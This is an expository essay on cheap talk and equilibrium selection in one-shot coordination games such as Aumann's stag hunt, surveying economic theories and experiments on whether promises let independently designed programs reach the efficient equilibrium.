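# Cheap talk before a single game: how independently designed algorithms can coordinate on the equilibrium that is best for all

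## A single game with a better and a worse equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A combination is stable if no player would gain by being the only one to change actions. Many games have more than one stable combination, and sometimes one of these is better for every player than the rest. Players can still end up in a worse one because each must choose without knowing what the others will do. Economists call the problem of which stable combination players will reach, or ought to reach, equilibrium selection.

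An obvious remedy is to talk first. Economists call messages cheap talk if they bind nobody and do not themselves change the payoffs, and they have disagreed for decades about how much such messages achieve between people. The same question arises for computer programs whose makers have never conferred, such as two companies' scheduling agents that must each pick one of two ways to share a loading dock. Such programs may lack the common language that people usually have when they talk before acting, as well as the shared past and future that people often have.

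### The matching game

*Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995) starts with one of the smallest possible examples, in which two players simultaneously choose between two actions. In the table below, player 1's payoff comes first in each cell. "Cooperate" is the name of the action played in the better outcome, and "defecting" in this game wrongs nobody.

| Matching game | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
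|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this definition cell by cell, holding each player's action fixed in turn and checking whether the other could do better. A player who switches alone drops from 3 to 0 if both were cooperating, and from 2 to 0 if both were defecting. In the two mismatched cells, either player would gain by switching. The game therefore has two equilibria in definite actions, plus a third in which both players randomise and each player's expected payoff is only 1.2.

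The outcome (3, 3) is the Pareto-dominant equilibrium, also called the efficient equilibrium, because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. The matching game is also a common-interest game in Anderlini's sense. This is a stronger condition, because it requires one payoff pair to be strictly better for both players than every other pair in the table, including pairs that are not equilibria.

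Anderlini reports a wide consensus that the worse equilibrium is unlikely, but it is hard to explain why. Both equilibria survive nearly every proposed refinement of the Nash concept. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, and a player who deviates alone from (2, 2) gets nothing.

### Aumann's game

The game theorist Robert Aumann published a less reassuring example in 1990. Farrell and Rabin (1996) retell it in *Cheap Talk* with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. They both do very well if they both hunt stag, and reasonably well if they both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she catches nothing, and the other has all the rabbits to herself.

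| Aumann's game | Calliope cooperates (stag) | Calliope defects (rabbits) |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis cooperates (stag) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis defects (rabbits) | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both (9, 9) and (7, 7) are equilibria, because a player who switches alone loses 1 from (9, 9) and 7 from (7, 7). Both players get more at (9, 9) than at any other pair, so this too is a common-interest game. But cooperating is much riskier than defecting. It yields 9 if the other hunter cooperates and 0 if not, while defecting yields 8 or 7.

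How sure must a player be of the other before cooperating makes sense? Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for that of a lone cooperator, c for that of defecting on a cooperator, and d for the payoff when both defect. Let p be the probability, in the player's own estimate, that the other will cooperate. Then:

- cooperating has an expected payoff of pa + (1 − p)b;
- defecting has an expected payoff of pc + (1 − p)d.

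Cooperating is the better reply when the first amount exceeds the second. Collecting terms turns that into p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The difference a − c is what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and d − b is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are positive in the two games, because otherwise one of the equilibria would not be an equilibrium. Solving for p yields the threshold belief, the probability above which cooperating is the better reply:

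p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

For the matching game, this is (2 − 0) / ((3 − 0) + (2 − 0)) = 2/5. For Aumann's game, it is (7 − 0) / ((9 − 8) + (7 − 0)) = 7/8. A player of Aumann's game who is 80 per cent confident that the other will cooperate should therefore defect, because the expected payoff is 7.8 from defecting and 7.2 from cooperating.

Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, derives the same fraction, in different notation, as the probability with which each player cooperates in the randomising equilibrium of a general stag hunt. The fractions match because a player is willing to randomise only when both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens exactly when the other player cooperates with probability p*.

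The threshold also gives a second way to rank equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. The better equilibrium is risk-dominant when p* is below one half, and the worse one is when p* is above it. In the matching game, the efficient equilibrium ranks first by both criteria. In Aumann's game, the worse equilibrium is risk-dominant, because cooperating against such an opponent yields 4.5 on average and defecting yields 7.5. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both criteria in 1988 and used both in their theory. Harsanyi later wrote that Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to use risk dominance alone, as *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) recounts.

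The conflict in Aumann's game arises because a mismatch gives the lone cooperator 0 and the defector 8. The threshold exceeds one half only if c + d is greater than a + b. When a mismatch hurts both players equally, b equals c, so d would have to be greater than a, which contradicts the assumption that mutual cooperation is better. Garrido-Merchán describes the two criteria as conflicting in a game where matching gives both players K or 0 and every mismatch gives both −P. That seems to be a slip, because the threshold in that game is P/(K + 2P), which stays below one half however large P is.

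People do end up in the worse equilibrium. Charness had students in Barcelona play Aumann's game for money over ten periods, with payoffs in pesetas ten times those in the table and random re-matching each period. Without messages, players cooperated in 29 per cent of choices, far below the 7/8 needed for cooperating to earn as much as defecting. Both players cooperated in 17 per cent of pairings, both defected in 60 per cent, and only one cooperated in the remaining 23 per cent. In a milder version, a lone cooperator got 50 instead of 0, which lowered the threshold to 2/3, and players cooperated in 40 per cent of choices. However, a test that counted each group of six players as one observation found no significant difference between the versions.

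### Adding a message stage

The extended game adds a stage of cheap talk before the original game. In the simplest version, each player sends one message at the same time, reads the other's message, and then acts. The messages don't change the payoffs in the original table.

Anderlini defines a strategy in the extended game as a message to send and a rule that assigns an action to every message the other player might send. If the only messages are "C" and "D", there are four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, take the action named in the other player's message, or take the opposite action. With two messages and four rules, each player has eight strategies, and the payoff table grows from four cells to sixty-four. The general definition in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) also allows longer conversations, in which players may exchange messages,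 toss coins and compute before they act, though each may act only once. It assumes that every recipient knows who sent a message and that no message arrives corrupted.

In some of the sixty-four combinations, both players cooperate and neither can gain by changing its message, its rule or both. For example, each player can send "C" and then play the action named in the other's message. This works in both the matching game and Aumann's game.

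However, the bad outcome of the original game is still possible. It can occur in what theorists call a babbling equilibrium of the extended game, in which messages carry no information and the players ignore them.

1. Suppose player 2 picks a message by tossing a coin, and defects whatever message comes back.
2. Player 1's own message then makes no difference. It does not enter the payoffs, and player 2's action does not depend on it.
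3. Player 2's message is of no use to player 1 either. The coin has no connection with the action, so after "C" and after "D" alike the probability that player 2 will cooperate is zero, which is below any threshold.
4. Player 1 therefore does best to defect after every message, for 7 instead of 0 in Aumann's game and 2 instead of 0 in the matching game. Tossing a coin for the message is as good as any other way of choosing it. Now player 1 is behaving exactly as player 2 does, and the same reasoning shows that player 2 has no reason to change.

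The coin ensures that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, applies after either message. If player 2 always sent "D", a "C" would have probability zero, and the rule is undefined after such an event. With the coin, both messages turn up regularly and neither carries any information.

The argument does not depend on the particular numbers or on having only two messages. In any game, a message stage adds equilibria and keeps all the original ones, which is why Farrell and Rabin can write that "it is always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless". They also consider the babbling equilibrium an absurd prediction for people who share a language, but that judgement rests on facts about people and languages that the definition of equilibrium leaves out. Garrido-Merchán points out to engineers that if two learning agents finish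 training with a channel that neither uses, they may well have converged correctly on one of the game's equilibria. A wider channel would not help them, because they need a way to select among equilibria.

### Built apart, played once

Several well-known ways to achieve cooperation are unavailable when independently designed programs play a game only once. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) surveys many of them, focusing mostly on the prisoner's dilemma, a harder game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

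Repetition is the most familiar way to sustain cooperation. In a game without a known end, a player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, and the threat of that punishment can keep both cooperating. A game played only once has no later rounds in which to punish and no earlier ones, so neither program can consult the other's record. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that repetition would not be enough anyway, since repeated games typically have a vast number of equilibria and the players must still choose among them.

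Players can also coordinate through common code. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and with no other program, they are in equilibrium. This fails if the two texts differ at all, as they will when the programs have separate makers. More robust programs simulate the opponent and usually copy its action, but they need to read its code, which they cannot do in a game where players only exchange messages. An agent might also reason that an opponent trained by the same method on similar data will probably choose as it does, so its own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate. Philosophers dispute that reasoning even for exact copies, and it has little basis when the programs have unrelated origins.

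Common training matters because agents trained separately can settle on different equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents that score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. One training run settles on the first symbol and another on the second. Agents score perfectly within each run, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores 0. This is a known hazard of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself.

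Independent designers are left with the payoff table, which both can read, and the messages. From the table, a program can instantly list and rank the equilibria of a game as small as Aumann's. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain why this is not enough. They observe that most AI work has aimed at computing or learning some equilibrium, partly because popular test cases are two-player games of pure conflict, where any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. In other games, each agent may play its part of a different equilibrium, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Designers therefore also have to get the players to coordinate on the same good equilibrium.

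Conitzer and Oesterheld consider agents that each favour an equilibrium slightly better for themselves. The same failure can occur when the agents' interests coincide. Suppose two designers write programs for Aumann's game, one using payoff dominance to choose an equilibrium and the other using risk dominance. Both theories are respectable, and both designers have computed an equilibrium correctly, but the first program cooperates, the second defects, and they score 0 and 8.

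## The view that talk is enough when words have a shared meaning

People who face a coordination problem usually talk about it, and Farrell and Rabin think the talk usually works. They imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together but are about to drive off separately. Their town has three equally good eateries and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good eatery and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, each gets 0, except that anyone alone at the station gets −2. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. Roberto could treat the remark as noise, as in a babbling equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin say that people who reason this way tend to eat alone.

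Economists call the premise of this argument the rich-language assumption. Before they meet, the players share a language with words for whatever they need to say, so a listener may disbelieve a message but never misunderstands it. To show what such a language adds, Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who wants an employer to know whether her ability is high or low. She could say "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, and this would also be an equilibrium as long as the employer read the words that way. Countless other codes would work equally well, and a common language settles in advance which one the players are using.

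### Two tests for a promise

A listener who understands a message must still decide whether to believe it. Farrell and Rabin look for two properties:

- A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.
- A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.

Suppose that player 1 in the matching game says "I will cooperate". If player 2 believes this, player 2 cooperates to get 3 instead of 0. Player 1 then gets 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so the message is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because player 1 wants player 2 to believe it only when player 1 really plans to cooperate. If player 1 secretly planned to defect, player 1 would get 2 if player 2 also defected and 0 if player 2 cooperated.

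"I will defect" also passes both tests, with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The listener would therefore believe either promise, and the speaker selects the better equilibrium by choosing which one to make. Farrell and Rabin state the result formally for the eatery game. If it is common knowledge that listeners believe messages with both properties, each player gets 3 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning every equilibrium in which the players' plans remain best replies after every possible message. This rules out babbling, which requires a listener to ignore a credible promise.

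In Aumann's game, "I will cooperate" is self-committing, since a player whose partner cooperates gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. It is not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect also wants the other to cooperate, and Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has weight but suspect that talk would still help the players cooperate a good deal. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, trace a firmer version of this view to a 1988 paper by Farrell, in which a self-committing message from a single speaker is enough for the players to coordinate.

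In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), Farrell considers firms that each want to be the only one to enter a market, and finds that talk cannot coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Suppose that two players each get 3 at their own favourite equilibrium, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they mismatch. In the symmetric equilibrium without talk, they coordinate 37.5 per cent of the time and each expects 0.75. If each first announces an action, and they carry out the announcements when these form an equilibrium and otherwise play as before, they coordinate about 49 per cent of the time and each expects 0.975. This is still less than the 1 that either could have had by accepting the other's favourite equilibrium. The matching game has no such conflict, so two speakers have no reason to contradict each other.

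This view is weakest in assuming that listeners believe credible messages. On a related point, Crawford (2017) notes in *Modeling Strategic Communication* that Farrell's 1988 paper showed that talk does not generally lead to an equilibrium unless one already assumes equilibrium in the whole game, including the talk. Later theorists have tried to derive listeners' belief from more basic assumptions.

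### Talking without a time limit

Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, assumes less about listeners, who need only give each credible announcement a little weight. The players know the game fully and can talk for as long as they like. They begin with a common forecast of what each will do, which may come from social convention and gives every action some probability. The conversation then works as follows.

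1. In each round, both players announce an action.
2. At the start, an announcement is credible if it is self-committing, which means that the action has a place in some equilibrium.
3. Later, it is credible if it is a best reply, or very nearly one, to either of two things: the current forecast of the other player, or the average of that player's credible announcements so far. Jamison calls this average the player's appearance.
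4. Each credible announcement shifts the forecast slightly, and listeners disregard the others.
5. Either player may wipe the slate clean at any time and build a new appearance.
6. If both appearances settle down, they become the players' beliefs on entering the game.

The scheme extends fictitious play, a learning rule in which players choose the best reply to the average of their opponents' past actions. In this scheme, the past rounds consist only of messages.

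Jamison first shows that if the conversation converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium or very close to one. Each player keeps making credible announcements forever, so each one's final position must be a best reply to the other's. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium can be the end of some conversation, including the one that gives each player 2 in the matching game.

The second result rules out conversations that end at an inefficient equilibrium. It also assumes that nobody uses a weakly dominated way of talking, meaning one that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. Suppose that both players of the matching game have long been announcing "defect". One of them can switch to announcing "cooperate". If the other does the same, each announcement is a best reply to what the other player now appears to intend, both remain credible, and the conversation moves towards the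 equilibrium where each player gets 3. If not, the first player can return to "defect" and lose nothing, because talk doesn't affect payoffs and can always continue. Jamison concludes that optimal conversations end at an efficient equilibrium, and that any efficient equilibrium can be the result. With more than two players, the theorem needs a stricter notion of efficiency that allows for coalitions.

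The step from "nothing to lose" to "dominated" seems too quick. Jamison's players cannot rule out any way the other side might talk. A partner might propose cooperating in round 100 of the conversation if left alone, but insist on defecting for ever if asked sooner, so it is better to wait against that partner. Two players who each wait for the other to propose will stay at a payoff of 2 each, and the argument does not show that either strategy is dominated. The conversation also has no last round, whereas a real program must eventually stop talking and act.

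### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Perfectly rational players may need talk less than ordinary ones do. Ellingsen and Östling describe a game in which one player chooses between a safe 10 and a gamble. The gamble pays 11 if the other player takes the action that is always better for themselves, and 0 otherwise. Someone certain that the other player is rational would gamble without any message. Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to refuse to risk 10 to gain 1 more, and to feel reassured if the other player announced that action. On this account, messages matter because players doubt one another's reasoning.

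They model that doubt with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not understand the payoffs, picks an action at random, announces it truthfully and ignores what others say. A level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Players who are indifferent between messages send the true one. Level 0 is mainly what level-1 players assume about others, and experimenters usually place most people at levels 1 to 3.

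Without talk, a level-1 player of Aumann's game faces an imagined coin-tosser and so takes the risk-dominant action, which is to defect. All higher levels then defect too. Talk changes this:

| Aumann's game | Only one speaks: the speaker | Only one speaks: the listener | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | says "defect" and defects | takes the action named | sends either message at random, then takes the action the other named |
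| Level 2 and above | says "cooperate" and cooperates | takes the action named | says "cooperate" and cooperates, whatever the other says |

A level-1 speaker expects the listener to ignore the message, so speaking does not make cooperation any safer. But a level-1 listener believes what it hears. A level-2 speaker knows this, and earns 9 if it promises to cooperate and does so, but 8 if it promises to cooperate and then defects. A level-2 listener expects to hear "defect" from a level-1 speaker. If it hears "cooperate" instead, it assumes the speaker is an honest level-0 player and cooperates. Players at higher levels have no reason to do anything else.

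When both players send messages, a level-1 player plans to follow the other's message. It does not yet know what that message will be, so it cannot truthfully announce its own move and picks a message at random. A level-2 player expects to face a level-1 player. It says "cooperate" and then cooperates even if it hears "defect", because a level-1 player acts on the message it receives, not the one it sends. A level-3 player expects the other player to cooperate and behaves like a level-2 player.

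Ellingsen and Östling prove that in every two-player common-interest game, players who all reason at least two steps reach the efficient equilibrium, whether one or both of them speak. In their proof, level 1 players believe messages and best-reply to them, so a level 2 player can obtain the best outcome in the table by announcing its part of that outcome and then playing it. The result covers both the matching game and Aumann's game.

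Talk can do harm when players reason less deeply. If two level-1 players both speak in Aumann's game, they follow each other's random messages, so all four outcomes are equally likely and each player expects 6, compared with 7 without talk. The loss is greater in the matching game. Level-1 players cooperate in that game without talk, because cooperating against an opponent who tosses a coin yields 1.5 and defecting yields 1. Two such players get 3 each without talk, but an average of 1.25 after both have spoken. One-way talk avoids this confusion, but in Aumann's game it leaves every level-1 speaker at the worse equilibrium. Ellingsen and Östling calculate that two-way talk is better on average than one-way talk in Aumann's game if fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1.

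Talk can also lower payoffs in other games by pulling players towards an equilibrium. In one version of Chicken, both players get 2.5 if both give way, and 3 and 1 if only one does. Without communication, level-1 and level-3 players both give way, although this is not an equilibrium. If one of them may speak, they settle on 3 and 1, an average of 2. In another game, a level-2 speaker announces one action and takes another, so the listener gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have received without communication. The listener stops believing the message only at level 3. Ellingsen and Östling construct larger games in which players need more reasoning steps to see through such lies as the number of actions grows. Crawford gives a similar explanation of the Allied deception before D-Day, in which the Allies faked preparations for a landing at Calais and the Germans believed the message.

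Ellingsen and Östling report that talk has no effect in their model without the small preference for truth, because a level-1 listener would then have no reason to connect a level-0 player's words with its action.

### Honesty as a tie-breaker

Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, meaning and games*, assume an equally slight preference for honesty, but in a large population whose members repeatedly meet in random pairs to play. The players' preferences are lexicographic, meaning that they prefer honesty only when payoffs are exactly tied. The common language specifies which actions are honest after each message. It must contain a precise message, such as "I will cooperate", for every action, and a null message that promises nothing.

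A single encounter can still go wrong under these assumptions. Both players can send the null message and defect, and neither can gain by changing. But Demichelis and Weibull show that such behaviour cannot last in the population:

1. In every equilibrium, some message goes unsent. Suppose that players sent them all. Every message in use must earn the same payoff, and the null message is never a lie, so the tie-breaker would rule out lying after any message. Whoever said "I will cooperate" would cooperate, and whoever said "I will defect" would defect. Sooner or later two such players would meet, and each would have done better to switch.
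2. Since nobody sends the spare message, it costs nothing to change how one would react to it. Reactions can drift until the population no longer punishes anyone who sends it.
3. A few newcomers can then use the spare message as a secret handshake. In Aumann's game, they cooperate with those who send it and defect against everyone else. They get 7 against the old population, like everybody else, and 9 against one another, so their numbers grow.

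No handshake can upset a population that already earns 9, because 9 is the highest payoff in the game. The efficient outcome is therefore the only evolutionarily stable one in any symmetric coordination game with one equilibrium that is best for both players. The coin-tossing babblers of the previous section fail at the first step, because a player earns nothing by saying "I will cooperate" and then defecting.

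The result concerns what players do, not whether they tell the truth. Demichelis and Weibull describe an equilibrium in which both players say "I will defect" and then cooperate. If one player honestly said "I will cooperate", the other would be puzzled and defect, so neither has a reason to start telling the truth.

Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, shows that the argument depends heavily on honesty being strictly a tie-breaker. In Heller's example, players choose among three actions and each get 3, 2 or 1 for matching and nothing otherwise. They first send one of four messages at random, then take the worst action if their messages coincide and the middle one if they differ. They average 1.75 instead of 3, yet this behaviour is evolutionarily stable when lying carries no penalty. If lying carries a small penalty that players weigh against their payoffs, they send the more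 heavily penalised messages slightly less often but otherwise behave as before, so the inefficient outcome survives however small the penalty is. Heller also reports earlier results for games with only two actions, where a large enough number of messages makes inefficient outcomes unstable even without any preference for honesty. The matching game and Aumann's game have two actions, so this objection applies less to them than to larger games. But in either case efficiency comes from drift and selection over many encounters, which are absent when two programs meet only once.

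### What two unrelated programs may lack

Suppose two companies number the actions of the matching game in opposite orders. One program sends "1" to mean that it will cooperate. The other reads this as a promise to defect, finds it credible and defects, so both get 0. The message was honest and passed both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Jamison assumes that the players have enough common history or culture to understand each other, and Ellingsen and Östling also assume a common language. Programs that exchange English sentences are more likely to understand each other than programs that exchange bare symbols, provided they use the same names for the same actions.

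A listener also needs to know the speaker's payoffs. Crawford assumes that the structure of the game is common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Without this, a program given the payoffs of the matching game might suspect that the other program has the payoffs of Aumann's game, and it could not then tell whether "I will cooperate" is self-signalling. In Demichelis and Weibull's model, individual players need less knowledge because successful strategies spread through the population whether or not anyone understands why, but this helps only a population with a history.

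The theories make different assumptions about honesty. Farrell and Rabin's speakers tell the truth only when doing so benefits them, while their listeners start from the literal meaning of a message. Ellingsen and Östling, like Demichelis and Weibull, assume that speakers prefer to tell the truth when lying would give them the same payoff. A designer could write that preference into a program without lowering its payoff, but the other program would still have to expect it. In Aumann's game, a player who promises to cooperate and does so gets 0 if the other program ignores every message and defects.

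## The view that a promise to cooperate proves nothing

Economists commonly use Nash equilibrium to describe what players can agree on when nothing binds them, since nobody gains by being the only one to break such an agreement. Catonini (2019), in *Self enforcing Agreements*, calls this well known for games in which everyone moves at once, but adds in a footnote that Aumann argued against it. Aumann made that argument in a 1990 chapter, *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*.

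In Aumann's game, even a speaker who means to defect wants the listener to cooperate, because the speaker then gets 8 instead of 7. Speakers therefore promise to cooperate whether or not they mean to, and the listener cannot tell which they intend. Clark (2013), in *Trust and Risk in Games of Partial Information*, describes the listener's suspicion that the speaker may mean to defect and may have promised to cooperate only for a chance at 8. In a passage that Charness quotes, Aumann concludes that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

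### What the listener should believe

Let p be the listener's probability, before any message, that the speaker will cooperate. Let q be the probability that a speaker who means to defect promises to cooperate. Speakers who really mean to cooperate always say so. By Bayes' rule, the listener's probability after hearing the promise is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 0.8 and every would-be defector makes the promise, so q is 1. The new probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), which is still 0.8 and below the threshold of 7/8, so the listener defects. Whenever q is 1, the denominator is 1 and the belief stays at p. The listener therefore cooperates if p is above 7/8 and defects if it is below, with or without the promise.

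The promise would carry some information if some would-be defectors were honest and did not make it. It would raise the listener's belief from 0.8 to above 7/8 if fewer than four in seven would-be defectors made it, or from 0.5 to above 7/8 if fewer than one in seven did. But the listener would then cooperate on hearing the promise, so each honest defector would give up a payoff of 1 by not making it. Speakers who care only about payoffs would start to lie, and q would rise again. A speaker who disliked lying enough to forgo that 1 would stay honest, so the argument depends on how much speakers mind lying as well as on the payoff table.

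In the matching game, a false promise that the listener believes lowers a would-be defector's payoff by 2, so nobody has a reason to make one. When q is 0, the formula gives 1 for any starting belief above zero. A listener who started with a belief of 0.1, far below that game's threshold of 2/5, would cooperate after hearing the promise.

The two games differ in whether a defector does better against a cooperator or against another defector. The height of the threshold doesn't matter, as an example in *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) shows. Two players each get 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does, while a lone investor loses 1 and the other player gains 1. The threshold is only 1/2, but a player who doesn't plan to invest still gains if the other does, so a promise to invest is again uninformative. A high threshold means that the listener needs a lot of persuading, but it doesn't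 make the promise less persuasive.

Lo uses this game to ask whether a shared language can make the promise informative. The listener may ignore the message or take it literally, but may not take it to mean its opposite. Lo then repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies. Whatever the speaker plans to do, saying "invest" is never worse than saying "not" and is sometimes better, so every strategy that says "not" is deleted. The listener still can't tell what the speaker will do, so no more strategies can be deleted and all four outcomes remain possible.

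In the matching game, the same procedure goes further:

1. Every speaker wants the listener to choose the same action, so the first round deletes both kinds of lie.
2. The listener now knows that messages are true, and the second round deletes the strategies that ignore them.
3. The speaker now knows that the listener will follow the message, and so promises to cooperate and does so.

Lo proves that the speaker can secure the best equilibrium in this way whenever the game is both self-committing and self-signalling.

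### Why anyone would promise and then defect

Mutual cooperation yields 9 and a successful deception only 8. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, explain that a speaker might still deceive because she doubts that her promise will work. Let r be the speaker's probability that the listener will believe the promise and cooperate, and suppose that the listener otherwise defects. The speaker should then keep the promise only if r is above the game's threshold of 7/8.

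Below that level, the speaker does best to promise to cooperate and then defect, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Doing so has an expected payoff of 7 + r, while honestly announcing defection yields only 7 if the listener then defects too. The speaker makes the same false promise as a malicious one would, but only out of caution.

Baliga and Morris also analyse a speaker who may have a fixed reason never to cooperate. Two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 if both firms invest, and nothing otherwise. Each firm also receives an amount x if the other invests, whatever it does itself. There is a one in five chance that firm 1's cost is 110, in which case it never invests, and firm 2 does not know firm 1's cost. Even if firm 2 were sure that a low-cost firm 1 would invest, its expected gain from investing would be 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90, or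 −10, so without talk neither firm invests.

Now suppose firm 1 speaks first. If x is −1, a high-cost firm 1 would lose if firm 2 invested, so it admits its cost is high. Firm 2 can therefore believe firm 1 when it reports a low cost, and there is an equilibrium in which both then invest. If x is +1, a high-cost firm 1 gains if firm 2 invests, so it also claims to have a low cost. Neither firm then invests in any equilibrium, even though the higher x makes joint investment more valuable to both.

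This result is stronger than Aumann's informal argument because it covers every equilibrium and needs no judgement about which are plausible. But it requires a large enough chance that the speaker would defect no matter what and still gain from the listener's cooperation. In Aumann's game, no promise could persuade the listener if that chance were above one in eight. Below that, this reasoning does not rule out cooperation.

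### Two speakers and longer conversations

Letting both players speak does not by itself defeat the argument. A player who plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, and so promises to cooperate too. Each player hears the same promise that anyone would have made, so their beliefs don't change. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested two-way messages in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000) and found support for Aumann's view that such agreements are fragile. Charness reports that in their version of the game, which also has a threshold of 7/8, players cooperated only half the time after both had promised to. However, McDaniel points out in *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (2011) that removing the incentive to mislead did not by itself bring their players to the better equilibrium.

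More rounds of talk don't solve this problem. A would-be defector can, without penalty, copy anything a would-be cooperator would say, so the conversation gives no evidence of which one is speaking. Extra rounds do help with accidental disagreement. Farrell and Rabin note that players with common interests who announce different plans can keep talking until their plans match.

Farrell and Rabin also cite a theorem that Rabin published in 1994. It says that with enough rounds of talk, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what they would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium. In Aumann's game, both players have the same favourite, which gives them 9 each, so every plausible equilibrium would give each player at least 9. To reach this result, the theorem must exclude babbling as implausible, because babbling remains an equilibrium however long the players talk and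 can leave them with 7 each. Someone persuaded by Aumann has no reason to accept that exclusion for this game.

### A program that announces one action and takes another

A designer can easily write a program that promises to cooperate and then defects, because sending a message and choosing an action are separate instructions. The table below shows the payoff in Aumann's game to the program named on the left when both programs send a message before acting.

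| Program | Against an honest program | Against a candid defector | Against a deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: sends "C", then takes the action named in the other's message | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Candid defector: sends "D" and defects | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Deceiver: sends "C" and defects | 8 | 7 | 7 |

If designers could write only the first two programs, the honest one would be the obvious choice, since it never does worse than the candid defector and sometimes does better. But the deceiver also never does worse than the candid defector, so a designer who wants to defect may as well lie. That leaves the honest program and the deceiver. Their payoffs against each other are 9, 0, 8 and 7, as in Aumann's original game, so the designers again face the problem that the messages were meant to solve.

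In the matching game, the deceiver gets 0 against the honest program, while the candid defector gets 2. The two score the same against every other program in the table. A designer therefore has no reason to write the deceiver, and without it the honest program is again the obvious choice.

A longer message, such as a statement that the sender's code is honest, makes no difference in Aumann's game, because the deceiver can send it too.

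### Where the two sides part

Farrell and Rabin, who expect talk to help despite Aumann's logic, give an example from business. One of two rival firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices. It would like its rival to agree even if it does not intend to cut its own output, so by Aumann's reasoning the proposal should have no effect. Yet antitrust law discourages such talk, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. This is a reason to doubt that Aumann's conclusion holds for people, but it does not identify a mistake in his argument. The example also differs from a single game between two programs because the firms meet repeatedly.

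Another reply, from Charness, is that a speaker who is confident of being believed does best to cooperate. If r is 0.95, keeping the promise yields 8.55 and breaking it yields 7.95. A listener who knows that the speaker is this confident has good reason to believe the promise, which justifies the speaker's confidence. Charness considers both this view and Aumann's internally consistent.

Farrell traced the disagreement to whether the speaker chooses an action or a message first. In a 1988 passage that Charness quotes, he finds Aumann's criticism compelling if the action comes first, but calls matters "rather unclear" if the message does. *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) formalizes this distinction. In its model, the speaker chooses a set of possible messages and then sends one. The set is credible if there is an equilibrium in which the speaker tells the truth and the listener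 believes it, whichever message in the set is sent. The model assumes that listeners believe messages from any credible set.

If the speaker talks before acting, the message set {"I will cooperate", "I will defect"} is credible in Aumann's game. A listener who believes either message matches the announced action, and the speaker then does best to follow through. So the speaker promises to cooperate, and both players get 9. If the speaker has already acted in secret, the set is not credible, because a speaker who had defected would claim to have cooperated. Talk then rules out none of the original game's three equilibria. Schlag and Vida note that these predictions match Charness's experimental results.

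Zultan (2013), in *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture*, reaches a similar result by splitting the speaker into one self that sends the message and another that acts. An equilibrium in which the message is fully informative exists only if the speaker sends the message before acting. Such an equilibrium need not be the only one. In another, described by Schlag and Vida, the speaker sends a message that leads both players to randomise, and each expects a payoff of 7.875, less than the 9 they would get if both cooperated. The other available message would lead both to defect.

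The two sides differ on whether to assume that the speaker expects the listener to believe the promise, and that the listener knows this. The order of decisions cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Baliga and Morris's doubtful speaker could send the message first and still defect. Aumann starts from the speaker's intended action and asks which message would go with it, while Farrell starts from the listener's belief and asks which action the speaker would then choose. Schlag and Vida get cooperation because they assume players share an understanding that listeners believe credible messages.

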